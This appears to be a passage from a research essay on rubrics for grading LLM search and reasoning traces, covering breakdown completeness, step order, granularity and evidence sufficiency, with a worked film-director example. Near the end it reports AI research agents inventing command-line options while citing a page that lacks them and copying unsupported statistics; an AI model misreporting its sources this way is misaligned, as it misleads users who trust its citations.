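| Together they suffice | Part of conciseness | Issue coverage | Completeness |
| None is redundant | Conciseness, goal orientation | Not scored | Conciseness |
| Answers reach the steps that need them | Not scored | Not scored separately | Links through shared names |
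| What the judge has to compare with | A rival breakdown | A tree of issues | The reference answer |

### Questions with several valid breakdowns

A reference tree makes omissions visible, but it records only one way of dividing the problem. Lee and colleagues faced this limitation with legal citations. They found at least 25 Supreme Court case numbers that a judgment could cite for a single point of law, but each judgment cited only one or two. A model that cited one of the others would be legally correct but marked wrong under the answer key, so they left citations out of the score.

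The film question has an alternative route too. If the passages give 2000 as the release year of *Khiladi 420*, the model needs only the name of the other film's director and his date of death. McDonald died in 1980, and the director of *Khiladi 420* was alive long after that. A trace that takes this route skips sub-problems 3 and 4 of the standard plan, and a judge using that plan as a reference would deduct points for both. The faulty four-line plan skips only sub-problem 4, so counting omissions ranks it above the valid trace. To rank them correctly, a judge has to work out whether the remaining facts are enough to answer the question.

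Wu and colleagues built *LogicGraph* to study problems of this kind. In their introductory example, the conclusion is that Emma can enter a vault. One set of premises supports this through a PIN, another through a fingerprint and a third through a security escort, and each set is a minimal support. A valid proof using the escort would lack most of the steps in a rubric based on the PIN route.

The benchmark has 900 problems with between 2 and 19 valid proofs each. A program constructs every problem backward from its conclusion, which gives the researchers a full list of the proofs, but they can check a proof's validity without it. A language model translates each step into formal notation, and a theorem prover called Prover9 checks that the step follows from the premises it cites and that the conclusion follows from the premises the solution uses. This procedure agreed with human experts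 on 95.22% of proofs, compared with 83.91% for the best language-model judge, even with reference solutions to consult.

So a grader can accept any valid route and still catch gaps, at least where a program can check entailment. A program can rarely do this for search traces, because retrieved passages are ambiguous natural text, unlike LogicGraph's synthetic premises. The shortcut through the year 2000 also depends on an unstated premise, that people direct films while they are alive. A human reader would supply this premise without noticing, but a theorem prover would reject the proof until someone added it.

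Another remedy would be to list every acceptable breakdown in advance, perhaps with a language model's help. LogicGraph's results suggest that such a list would be incomplete. Gemini 3 Pro found at least one valid proof for 96.11% of the problems, but when prompted to find as many as possible, it found an average of 59.60% of the available proofs. Its coverage fell from 70.03% on problems with two to four proofs to 48.47% on those with eight or more.

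Yan and colleagues' method does not need a list, because it accepts any chain from the answer to the question. But its conciseness score counts only one chain, so a trace that established Emma's access by PIN and then confirmed it through the escort rule would lose points for the confirmation, even though it is sensible to check a result by a second, independent route.

For search questions, a workable compromise is to use the reference tree to flag traces for closer inspection. When a trace lacks a listed sub-problem, the judge would check whether the facts the trace established are still enough to answer the question, and deduct points only if they aren't. The four-line film plan would then lose points, but the shortcut wouldn't. This makes the task harder because the judge has to follow an argument that isn't in the reference.

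## Order: whether steps come when their inputs are ready

The order question in the Thinker rubric is whether the model solves the sub-problems in sequence or out of order, for example by "jumping between steps". This wording covers two faults. In a dependency violation, the model uses a result before establishing it. It might give a date of death for the director of *Hit Parade of 1947* before finding out who the director was. In a branch switch, the model leaves one line of inquiry for another. It might find that McDonald directed *Hit Parade of 1947*, look up who directed *Khiladi 420*, and only then return to McDonald's death.

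A dependency violation, in which a step comes before its inputs are ready, breaks step coherence, but a branch switch doesn't, because McDonald's name is still in the trace when a later step uses it. Xu and colleagues published only one order score for each model, so a reader can't tell whether the few traces GPT-4 marked down had dependency violations or branch switches.

### Counting dependency violations and branch switches

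A grader who has listed the dependencies can count both faults. Let D be the set of dependencies, where (i, j) means that sub-problem j needs the answer to sub-problem i. Let t(i) be the point in the trace at which the model establishes the answer to i. The violation rate is the share of dependencies whose later step comes before its input:

V = |{(i, j) ∈ D : t(j) < t(i)}| / |D|

The film plan has four dependencies. If the model solves the sub-problems in the order 2, 1, 3, 4, 5, it violates one of them, because sub-problem 2 needs the answer to sub-problem 1. V is then 0.25. If the trace never answers sub-problem 1, t(1) doesn't exist, and the fault is an incomplete breakdown rather than a bad order.

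The number of branch switches is the number of times two consecutive lookups belong to different branches. Sub-problems 1 and 2 form one branch, and 3 and 4 form the other. Sub-problem 5 joins the branches, so it belongs to neither.

Four lookups can come in 24 orders. Sub-problem 1 comes before 2 in half of these, and 3 comes before 4 in half of those, which leaves six orders that violate no dependency:

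| Order of lookups | Branch switches |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 4, 2 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 2, 4 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 4, 2 | 3 |

Only two of the six orders finish one branch before starting the other. In the order 1, 3, 2, 4, the model looks up both directors and then both dates of death. This order violates no dependency, but it switches branches three times, the most possible with four lookups.

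A judge's verdict on order may depend on how the plan numbers its sub-problems. If the plan lists the two directors as sub-problems 1 and 2 and their dates of death as 3 and 4, a model that follows it would run the same searches as before, but they would now be in numerical order, and a judge who checked the numbers would pass it. Without a written plan, the same judge might think the model was jumping between films.

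Searching makes some violations unlikely, because a model usually needs McDonald's name before it can search for his death. This may be one reason why even Search-R1, which writes no plan, scored well on order. But steps can be in the right order and still use a wrong input. If Thinker had kept its guess that Mary Loos directed the film and then searched for her date of death, V would still be 0, because the name came before the search, and the mistake would be one of groundedness.

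### Whether branch switching deserves a penalty

Xu and colleagues support their preference for sequential solving by comparing it to how human experts work. They write that experts divide a large problem into smaller ones and tackle them one by one. Finishing one branch at a time also helps the reader, who otherwise has to remember where each branch stopped. Remembering is easy with two films, but with ten the reader would have to read ten names before reaching the first date.

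The main argument against penalizing branch switches is speed. Neither director's name depends on the other, so a system can search for both names at once and then for both dates, which takes two rounds of searching instead of four. Listing the steps round by round gives the order 1, 3, 2, 4, so a penalty for branch switches would lower the system's score for using the faster method.

*Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues, 2025) describes a general design that allows this. A language model gives each sub-problem an identifier, such as P-1, and uses it to refer to that sub-problem's result, much as Thinker uses #1. A scheduler starts each sub-problem only after the ones it depends on are solved. In a parallel version, only sub-problems with unmet dependencies would wait.

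They tested the method with Meta's Llama 3 70B on exercises such as replacing every word in a list with its length and then reversing the list. It did better than ordinary step-by-step prompting once the list had more than about five to seven words, and it took less time. This isn't direct evidence for parallel search, because the exercises involved no retrieval and the paper mentions parallel solving only as a further way to save time. The paper also describes a realistic dependency fault. If the model writes a reference in the wrong syntax, the next sub-problem can arrive as "Reverse the following list:" with no list.

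It therefore makes sense for an order criterion to deduct points for dependency violations and only report the number of branch switches. A dependency violation leaves a step without support. A branch switch makes the reasoning somewhat harder to follow, but a program can fix this by sorting the lookups by branch before an auditor sees them, since all six orders are logically equivalent.

### Scoring against a reference order

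*Beyond Final Answers* (2026) presents CRYSTAL, a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text. To score order, CRYSTAL matches the model's steps to those in a reference solution, finds the largest set of matched steps that follow the reference order, and divides the size of that set by the number of matched steps. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 0.560, which the paper interprets as 44% of its matched steps being out of sequence.

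This kind of score can rank a harmless reordering below one that violates a dependency. In the film question, if the reference order is 1, 2, 3, 4, a trace that starts with the other film, in the order 3, 4, 1, 2, scores 0.5, although it finishes each branch in turn and violates no dependency. A trace in the order 2, 1, 3, 4 scores 0.75 despite violating one. Some of GPT-5-mini's 44% could also be harmless reordering, so the score alone doesn't support the paper's conclusion that no model keeps its reasoning in a coherent order.

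Very short traces also score well too easily. Two small models, InternVL3.5-1B and MiniCPM-v2.6, scored 0.807 and 0.854. *Beyond Final Answers* attributes these scores to the models having only two or three matched steps. Even in random order, two steps would score 0.75 on average and three would score 0.67.

### Grading whether premises come before their use

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026), which covers medical answers, comes closer to grading dependencies. Unlike the Thinker rubric, it includes a written description of each score from 1 to 5. A response scores 1 for coherence if it is disjointed or contradictory, with steps in an unusable order or reliant on information it never introduced. It scores 3 if a reader can generally follow it but it has one notable unexplained transition, misplaced step or unresolved tension. To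 score 5, it must establish relevant premises before using them, connect its intermediate conclusions explicitly, and integrate competing lines of reasoning without contradiction.

These anchors allow the order 1, 3, 2, 4. A doctor weighing two diagnoses has good reason to alternate between them as test results arrive, and the top anchor permits this. The middle anchor is less precise, since a score of 3 could mean either a misplaced step or an unresolved contradiction. The anchors are an example of how to word an order criterion, but Jiang and colleagues haven't yet tested whether different raters would give the same scores, so it isn't yet clear whether the wording works.

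Whether the judge reads the trace step by step or all at once may also matter. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (2025) defines coherence as whether a step logically follows from the preceding steps, and human experts labelled steps in maths solutions by this definition. The paper's step-by-step method, CaSE, agreed with the experts significantly better than judges that scored whole traces at once. Hindsight could explain part of the difference, because a judge who has read the entire film trace knows that the director is McDonald and may not notice that the model relied on his name before finding it.

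*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests whether judges notice missing premises. GPT-4o rewrote correct maths solutions to introduce several kinds of error. In 756 of the 6,216 test problems, the rewritten solution lacks a premise, assumption or condition that the reasoning needs. The judge marks each step as right or wrong. The score combines its performance on sound and faulty steps, and random marking scores about 50.

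People scored 81.6 on these problems. GPT-4o scored 62.5, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model tested on a smaller sample, had the highest model score at 63.3. Models trained to score reasoning steps averaged 54.4. These judges are now old, so the gap is weak evidence about current ones, but it is relevant to the Thinker scores because GPT-4 is older still.

Song and colleagues' test uses problems with missing premises, so it doesn't cover premises that come late. A researcher could test for those by swapping neighbouring steps in a sound trace. In the film trace, the judge should object when sub-problems 1 and 2 are swapped, because a step then comes before its input. It should accept a swap of 2 and 3, because the resulting order 1, 3, 2, 4 is harmless. A judge that objected to both swaps would be reacting to an unfamiliar order rather than a missing input.

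### Reading a shuffled trace

A cruder test is to shuffle all the steps at once. This doesn't always make a trace incoherent, although Lee and Hockenmaier call it an intuitive way to obtain incoherent traces. A random shuffle of the four film lookups leaves every dependency intact a quarter of the time, so researchers who use shuffled traces to test a judge should first check that each one breaks a dependency.

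In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can read the answer off a finished trace when its steps are out of order. Three models first solved problems in maths, science and programming. The researchers then shuffled the lines of each trace and gave it back to the model that had written it. They added a phrase such as "Thus, the answer is" so that the model had to answer immediately and could not solve the problem afresh. Without any trace, a model called OLMo solved 28% of the maths problems when it could reason freely, but none when it had to answer immediately.

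The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after shuffling:

| | OLMo | GPT-OSS | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 78.0 → 78.0 | 91.3 → 90.9 | 88.7 → 89.7 |
| Science | 58.1 → 55.6 | 71.2 → 71.2 | 78.8 → 78.8 |
| Programming | 55.9 → 46.3 | 50.3 → 43.4 | 63.5 → 61.0 |

The paper's abstract gives the loss as less than half a percentage point. This is true for maths but not for programming, where OLMo lost almost ten points and GPT-OSS almost seven.

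Shuffling reduces accuracy only slightly in maths, partly because the traces often contain the answer. When Chen and colleagues hid every occurrence of the answer, GPT-OSS's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 73.3%, and shuffling the lines as well lowered it by only another two points. Order mattered more when they also hid all the letters, leaving little more than numbers and symbols. Shuffling then reduced accuracy from 68.1% to 51.8%.

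A right answer is therefore weak evidence that the steps came in a sensible order. But the experiment covers only the last stage, in which the model reads a complete trace. Order matters before that stage, while the model is still searching, because it needs McDonald's name to write its next query.

### Training on shuffled traces

Order has a much larger effect when a model learns to write traces. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) collected 4,618 correct maths traces from one model and used them to train another, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They then repeated the training with altered data. In some versions they changed the content, for example by putting random digits in the traces or using other traces that ended in wrong answers. In others they changed the structure by shuffling steps, deleting them or replacing them with steps from other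 problems, but kept the worked solution that follows the reasoning.

| Training traces | Average accuracy on four maths tests (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 |
| All steps from other problems | 44.5 |

The paper's printed average for the model without this training is 56.7, but the model's four test scores average 54.2. Using 54.2, training on correct traces added 12.1 points and training on shuffled traces added only 1.9. Training on traces with wrong answers helped almost as much as training on correct ones. The paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", overstates this, because randomising every digit ruined the model's performance.

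The model trained on shuffled traces also wrote disorderly ones. More than 92% of its responses opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. It referred to calculations and cases that it had never introduced. It had apparently learned these failures of step coherence from its examples.

This evidence is about order in training data. It doesn't support grading traces for order, because Li and colleagues didn't grade any traces that way or check whether better-ordered traces had better answers. Random shuffling both breaks dependencies and switches between lines of thought, so the results don't show which causes the harm.

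In *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does*, Qianxi He, Qianyu He and colleagues (2025) had a language model write solutions to logic problems and list which earlier steps each step used. They then trained three models on these solutions plus reordered copies that respected every dependency. Average accuracy was about two to three points higher than with the original solutions alone, though the extra examples may account for some of the gain. Models trained on randomly shuffled copies did worse than those trained on copies that respected dependencies in 15 of 18 comparisons, and better in the other three. The largest drop was 7.6 points, on a dataset called FOLIO, but most were under three points. The results suggest that a model can learn from steps in many different orders, but learns somewhat better when inputs come before the steps that use them.

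Qianxi He and colleagues explain the larger drops on FOLIO with an index of how freely a solution's steps can move:

index = number of valid orders / number of all orders

For the four film lookups, the index is 6/24, or 0.25. About half of the FOLIO solutions scored below 0.1, which the paper takes as a sign of strong dependencies. But the index also falls as solutions get longer, so a low value may mean only that a solution has many steps. Including the final comparison, which has to come last, lowers the film plan's index to 6/120, or 0.05, although the model can still choose among the same six orders.

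### Backtracking

These counts assume that a model solves each sub-problem once, but sometimes it should go back. Suppose a model mistakes *Hit Parade of 1941* for the 1947 film, records the wrong director and looks up his date of death. When it later retrieves a passage that names McDonald as the director of the 1947 film, it returns to sub-problem 1, corrects the name, looks up McDonald's date of death and then makes the comparison. A grader who reads the order question strictly would count this as jumping between steps, even though the answer would be less reliable if the model had ignored the passage and carried on in order.

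A grader can allow for this by treating the corrected answer as a new step and requiring later steps to use it. The corrected film trace then has no violations. If the model had corrected the name but kept the other man's date of death, the final comparison would use an outdated result, a serious error that a judge who looks only for jumps could miss.

Several researchers treat going back to earlier steps as part of good reasoning. Jiang and colleagues draw on accounts of clinical reasoning in which doctors form a view of the problem and revise it as they gather information. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tell their model that it may fix mistakes in earlier results when it combines them. *Modeling Hierarchical Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* treats backtracking as one of six reasoning states and studies which transitions between states tend to precede right or wrong answers. Studying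 transitions is more informative than counting all backtracking as a fault, because the value of going back depends on when the model does it.

Li and colleagues also conclude that models benefit from examples of handling errors and dead ends. They found that training a model on only the clean worked solutions, with all the reasoning steps deleted, left it worse than before training. They acknowledge that the model also wrote shorter responses, which may explain some of the decline. Removing only the sentences with a word such as "wait" from the training traces made little difference. The model still scored 63.0%, so a judge shouldn't take such words as evidence that a model has reconsidered anything.

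Going back to an earlier step is not always useful. In the Keitel trace, the model searches again for a birth date it had just found. A judge can tell good backtracking from bad by checking whether something in the trace gave the model a reason to go back, and whether the model then redid every step that relied on the old answer.

Thinker's design limits this kind of correction. The model can search several times within a sub-problem, but Xu and colleagues describe no step for reopening one it has already answered. If a passage about *Khiladi 420* revealed a mistake about *Hit Parade of 1947*, the program would still move on to the next line of the plan.

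## Granularity: whether sub-problems are of similar size

The Thinker rubric's granularity question refers to "complexity or scope" but gives no unit, so whether two sub-problems are the same size depends on what a judge counts. For example, "Who directed *Hit Parade of 1947*?" and "Given #2 and #4, which film's director died first?" are each one sentence long, but the model probably has to search to answer the first and only has to compare two dates to answer the second.

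### Choosing a unit

One option is to count the operations in each sub-problem, where an operation is one lookup or one inference. Each of the five sub-problems in Thinker's film plan contains one operation. Search-R1 divided the same question into three steps, which contain 1, 1 and 3 operations. The first two steps find the directors, and the third is "Who died first, Frank McDonald or Neeraj Vora?" (Vora directed *Khiladi 420*), which requires two lookups and a comparison.

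The coefficient of variation, or CV, turns these counts into a score. It is the standard deviation of the step sizes divided by their mean:

CV = σ / μ, where σ = √(Σ(s_i − μ)² / n)

Here s_i is the size of step i, n is the number of steps, and μ is their mean size. A CV of 0 means all steps are the same size. Search-R1's steps have a mean of 1.67 and a standard deviation of 0.94, so their CV is about 0.57. The five-step plan has a CV of 0.

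Other units give other results:

| Unit | Five-step plan | CV | Search-R1's steps | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 3 | 0.57 |
| Lookups | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.50 | 1, 1, 2 | 0.35 |
| Inferences | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 0, 0, 1 | 1.41 |
| Sentences | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

Search-R1's steps are more even in size than the five-step plan's when we count only lookups or only inferences, and equally even when we count sentences. Operations are the most sensible of these units because they cover all the work, but counting them gives finding an obscure director's date of death the same weight as comparing two years.

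Difficulty is closer to what "complexity" usually means. To measure it, a grader could give the model each sub-problem many times, along with the answers it depends on, and record how often the model fails. The results would apply only to that model and search engine, and would probably show that single lookups vary in difficulty. When Xu and colleagues limited Thinker to one search per sub-problem, its average exact match on seven test sets was 0.415, compared with 0.442 when they allowed up to two. One search was therefore often not enough, even though Thinker's format gives each lookup its own sub-problem.

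### How the cutting rule changes the score

A numbered plan marks where each sub-problem begins and ends. In a free-form trace, the grader has to decide where to cut, and the step sizes depend on that decision. Suppose Search-R1 finds both dates of death with one search, then writes three short paragraphs: one on McDonald's death, one on Vora's, and one comparing them. If the grader cuts the trace at each search, the sizes are 1, 1 and 3, and the CV is 0.57. If the grader cuts at blank lines, every step has one operation and the CV is 0.

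The most common way to split a reasoning trace into steps is at blank lines, according to *TRACES* (2026), which lists several alternatives and finds no agreement on what a step is. This rule produces very different steps for different models. In *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026), it divided one maths model's traces into about 16 steps of 77 tokens each, but a trace from a model that reasons at greater length could have 174 steps. *StepWiser* (2025) points out that the rule can also separate an explanation from its equation. Lee and Hockenmaier attribute such inconsistencies to the format of the training data, so a poor granularity score may reflect how a model formats its text more than how it divides problems.

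A language model can make the cuts instead, but *Reasoning Jury* (2026) warns that the model's boundaries change from run to run and that it may alter the text. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares a rule-based program with GPT-5 Mini on 545 traces. Of the program's pieces, 91.5% matched GPT-5 Mini's steps, 8.4% were too large, and fewer than 0.1% were too small. This is good agreement, but nearly all the errors are oversized pieces, which affects a measure of evenness. If all the true steps were equal and 8.4% of the pieces contained two steps, the CV would be about 0.26 instead of 0.

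The same problem affects FActScore, an established fact-checking metric. A language model splits a text into claims, and the FActScore is the percentage of those claims that a reference source supports. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) used biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models, and found that changing only the splitting method changed the FActScores. Some methods also split the text more finely than others, and the average number of claims per biography that were faithful to the original sentences ranged from 20.0 to 42.3.

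One of their example sentences is "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was English and was not a food critic. If a method splits the sentence into four claims, one for his nationality and one for each occupation, two are true and the score is 50%. If it splits the sentence into "Babbage was a French mathematician" and "Babbage was a philosopher and food critic", both claims are false and the score is 0%. If it extracts only "Babbage was a mathematician", the score is 100%.

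Wanner and colleagues prefer the method that produces the largest number of faithful claims, because small claims make it easier to find exactly what is wrong. This makes sense for checking a finished text, but smaller pieces have a drawback for a model that is still searching, since each new sub-problem may require another search.

### Consistent size and suitable size

A model can achieve perfect consistency without dividing the question. If it sends the whole film question to the search engine, the trace has one step of five operations, and the CV is 0. A judge given only the Thinker rubric's wording could pass this trace on granularity, since it has no second sub-problem to compare with the first. The CV also doesn't reflect the absolute size of the steps, so a trace with three steps of four operations each gets the same score as a trace with three steps of one operation each.

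An experiment in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) illustrates that chunks of reasoning can be equal in length but still too short or too long. The method trains a model to reason more briefly by cutting its traces into equal chunks and penalising those that contribute little. On the maths test MATH-500, accuracy was 83.6% with 150-token chunks and 86.5% with 350-token chunks. On the harder AIME24, moving from 350 to 650 tokens lowered accuracy from 34.0% to 29.0% and lengthened the average response from 4,915 tokens to 7,658. These chunks were units for training, not sub-problems that the model had posed, so the best sizes don't carry over to search.

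There is also some evidence that good reasoning is uneven. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, measured each step by the model's average uncertainty about the next token:

ID_i = (1/M_i) Σ_t H_t, where H_t = −Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v)

M_i is the number of tokens in step i, and p_t(v) is the probability the model gives token v at position t. The researchers sampled five traces for each maths question and selected one by how evenly this measure was spread. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME2025, selecting the most uneven trace gave 52% accuracy, compared with 33% for the most even.

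This result is less general than it looks, because the most uneven traces did better in only 7 of 12 comparisons across three models and four maths tests. Smooth changes between steps were a more reliable sign of a correct answer, beating abrupt changes in ten comparisons and tying in two. The result also concerns uncertainty, which is different from the amount of work in a step. Even so, the results don't support the idea that steps in a good trace should all be alike.

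### The case for small, even steps

The main argument for small steps is that they make searches more precise. *Hi-Q* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026) gives the example of a question that asks when a battle began but identifies the battle only by its location, the birthplace of the performer of the album "III". A search for the whole question may return passages that match "III" or "battle" but don't connect the performer, the birthplace and the battle. A search for the performer alone has a much narrower target.

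They tested this on a cleaned set of 279 MuSiQue questions that a model couldn't answer from its first search. Searching for the whole question found every necessary passage only 7.9% of the time, compared with 42.7% after the system split the questions, counting the same number of passages. The first figure is low partly because the researchers chose questions on which the first search had failed, but the improvement shows that narrower queries could often find the missing passages.

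Small steps can also help when a model combines what it has found. In another test, Kim and colleagues gave a model the correct plan for 400 constructed questions, each requiring two to five facts. The model got 98.5% of the questions right when it combined the answers two at a time, but only 71.0% when it combined them all at once.

Small steps also make errors easier to locate, as in the burns example. If Search-R1 searches for who died first and returns the wrong man, the mistake could be in either date or in the comparison, whereas the five-step plan has a separate answer for each. The steps needn't be exactly equal in size, though. A plan with four single lookups and one bundled comparison is still easier to audit than one with two large, equal steps.

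Finer steps don't always improve accuracy. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrote two roadmaps for each maths problem, a coarse one with two intermediate milestones and a fine one with about eight. A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, succeeded on 11 of 33 problem families with the coarse roadmaps and 10 with the fine ones. Under a second test condition, the figures were 13 and 12. The fourfold change in granularity made almost no difference, though a sample of 33 could miss a moderate effect and the problems didn't involve search.

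### Splitting only what the model can't solve

The alternative to uniform steps is to try each problem whole and split it only if that fails. *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) is an early example, used for tasks such as finding a mug, cleaning it and putting it on a desk in a simulated house. One language model attempts the task. If it reports failure, another writes a plan, usually of three to five sub-tasks, and the process repeats for each sub-task up to a maximum depth. "Find a mug" might remain one step if a mug is on the counter, or become several if the model has to search the cabinets.

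With GPT-3.5, this method succeeded on 52% of tasks in a crafting game, compared with 27% for a fixed plan and 19% for a model that worked without a separate plan. It used about as many model calls as methods that retried the whole task, but more than the fixed plan. It split harder tasks further, averaging 1.9 levels of splitting for recipes two levels deep and 2.8 for recipes three levels deep. The models are old and the tasks weren't question answering, so the results mainly illustrate the principle.

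Hi-Q applies the same principle to search, treating a sub-problem as small enough once a language model can answer it from the retrieved passages. In a step called granularity assessment, the model receives a question and the passages, and either answers or returns "null". If it returns "null", the system splits the question into exactly two parts, the second of which depends on the first. The system uses another prompt to check that the two parts preserve the original meaning and to repair them if necessary. It then repeats the assessment on each part, down to a maximum of four levels.

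Kim and colleagues compared this with splitting every question, whether or not the model could already answer it. They used only 300 questions because always splitting took so much computation. Hi-Q's exact match was 60.7% and the always-split version's was 57.3%, a difference of ten questions. They also compared Hi-Q, on 3,000 questions, with a version that wrote its whole breakdown at the start, as Thinker does. Hi-Q scored 57.9% and the fixed breakdown 51.5%.

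Deeper splitting still takes more model calls and time. The standard version of Hi-Q averaged 5.7 model calls and 13.5 seconds per question. A lighter version, which could split a question only once and wrote shorter explanations, averaged 2.9 calls and 4.8 seconds, but its exact-match score was 3.3 points lower.

Li, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *D²F-ReAG*, report a larger difference in resource use. Their system splits a question if a language model rates its reasoning 7 or lower out of 10. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, unsplit questions averaged 9.5 seconds and 2,267 tokens, while split questions averaged 73.5 seconds and 13,321 tokens. Accuracy was 71.9% without splitting and 67.3% with it. The overall averages imply that these two figures cover different questions, with about 65% in the unsplit group. Because the system splits the questions that are harder for it, the lower accuracy doesn't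 mean that splitting did harm.

The right size for a sub-problem also depends on the model, because a question that one model has to divide may be a single step for another. Without search, GPT-5 answered 25.0% of Kim and colleagues' MuSiQue questions correctly, while GPT-4o-mini answered 13.1%.

A granularity score can penalise a system for adapting in this way. Suppose one passage names McDonald as the director of *Hit Parade of 1947* and gives his date of death, but the facts about Vora are in two separate passages. A system like Hi-Q could answer the first half of the question in one step and need two for the second half. Including the final comparison step, the steps contain 2, 1, 1 and 1 operations, and the CV is 0.35. Splitting the first step would reduce the CV to 0, but it would add a search for information the system already had.

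The questions in the Thinker rubric's published results come from HotpotQA, where Hi-Q split only 10.7% of questions. About nine in ten Hi-Q traces would therefore have a single step and be consistent by definition. Many of the rest could lose points for uneven steps that suited the available passages.

A judge could avoid this by deducting points for a large step only if it caused a problem, for example if Search-R1's bundled query failed to find both dates. But the rubric already has a question about whether the passages can answer each sub-problem, so one failed search would lower two of the four scores.

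## Retrieved evidence: whether the passages answer the sub-problem

The last question in the Thinker rubric is whether the retrieved passages can directly answer the sub-problems. Xu and colleagues call the score for this question search efficiency, but it doesn't track the number of searches or the time taken. Thinker scored highest even though it was the slowest, at 0.34 seconds per question compared with 0.17 for ReSearch. ReSearch scored above Search-R1 even though it searched most often, averaging 3.73 searches per question compared with 3.60 for Search-R1 and 3.58 for Thinker.

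### Relevance, sufficiency, support and use

The rubric covers only whether the passages are sufficient, meaning that they contain enough information to answer the sub-problem. Sufficiency is easy to confuse with three other properties: relevance (the passages are about the right subject), support (the recorded answer follows from them), and use (they influenced what the model wrote).

Suppose the sub-problem is "When did Frank McDonald die?" and the correct year is 1980. The four properties can come apart in several ways:

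| Retrieved passages | Recorded answer | Relevant | Sufficient | Supported | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography with the year 1980 | 1980, read from the passage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biography with the year 1980 | 1980, recalled from training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Biography with the year 1980 | 1908, miscopied | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Biography with the wrong year, 1985 | 1985, read from the passage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
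| Biography without a date of death | 1980, recalled from training | Yes | No | No | No |
| Articles about other McDonalds | None | No | No | – | – |

A judge who follows the rubric passes the first four rows, though two have the wrong year, and fails the fifth, which has the right year. The first two rows would look the same in a trace.

Relevant passages often lack the fact needed to answer the question. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, give the example of asking when the director of *Parasite* was born. One passage names Bong Joon-ho as the director, and another gives his year of birth. If a passage about the film's awards replaces the second, both passages are about *Parasite*, but neither gives the year he was born.

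Their tests show that word overlap barely separates answerable from unanswerable questions when both are about the passage's topic. On the SQuAD 2.0 dataset, counting how many of a question's words appear in the passage ranked answerable questions above unrelated ones 99.3% of the time. When people had written the unanswerable questions specifically about the passage, the same count ranked the answerable ones higher only 57.3% of the time, where chance is 50%.

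An answer can also cite a relevant source that doesn't support it. In an example from *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), an AI research agent invented a procedure for scheduling changes in computing capacity, including command-line options. It cited a real documentation page on a similar topic, but the page doesn't contain those options. In another example, one agent's notes contained unsupported statistics with a citation attached, and a second agent copied both into its report. The report agreed with the notes, so only a check against the original source would reveal the error. A judge needs the passages themselves because the model's summary of them may already contain the mistake.

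### A sufficiency check, step by step

The standard definition comes from Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*. For a question Q and retrieved text C:

C is sufficient for Q if and only if there exists an answer A′ that is plausible given the information in C.

"Plausible" means that A′ could be an answer to the question, so the answer to a question about a birthplace must be a location. It doesn't have to be correct, which is why the passage with the wrong year counts as sufficient in the table. The definition also doesn't require a reference answer, which suits sub-problems because test sets usually supply one only for the original question.

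A judge could apply the definition to the film trace as follows:

1. Fill in the sub-problem. "When did #1 die?" becomes "When did Frank McDonald, the director of *Hit Parade of 1947*, die?"
2. Collect the text that reached the model. Systems often shorten passages to save space. In *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026), 27% of the HotpotQA questions for which the search found every necessary paragraph lost the answer at this stage.
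3. Set outside knowledge aside. The judge's instructions in *S2G-RAG* (2026) require a verdict of "insufficient" if the text doesn't clearly support an answer, even if the judge knows the answer.
4. Look for an answer of the right kind, combining passages if necessary. Joren and colleagues don't let the judge supply missing links. If the text places the birth of Bob's mother in New York, that doesn't establish where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it also names her as Alice and gives New York as the birthplace of all Alice's children.
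5. Check for competing answers. If the text gives dates of death for two men called Frank McDonald, something in it has to identify the director.
6. Give a verdict and name any gap. The *S2G-RAG* judge lists the missing facts, which a system can use to write its next query. *MARA* (2026) adds a middle verdict, "Partially Sufficient", for text that is relevant but lacks critical details.

The word "directly" in the Thinker rubric complicates step 4. A strict judge might fail passages that answer a sub-problem only when combined, even though they are sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition.

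Step 5 is a problem even in Thinker's own training data. Xu and colleagues print an example they used to teach the model to judge whether its passages are sufficient. The question is who hosts "Splash!", and the passages cover an American series called *Splash*, an international franchise and an Argentinian version. The target answer is that the passages are sufficient and that the host is Joey Lawrence, one of two hosts of the American series. But in the passage on the Argentinian version, the title is "Splash!", with the exclamation mark as in the question, and the host is someone else. Nothing in the question or passages establishes which show is meant.

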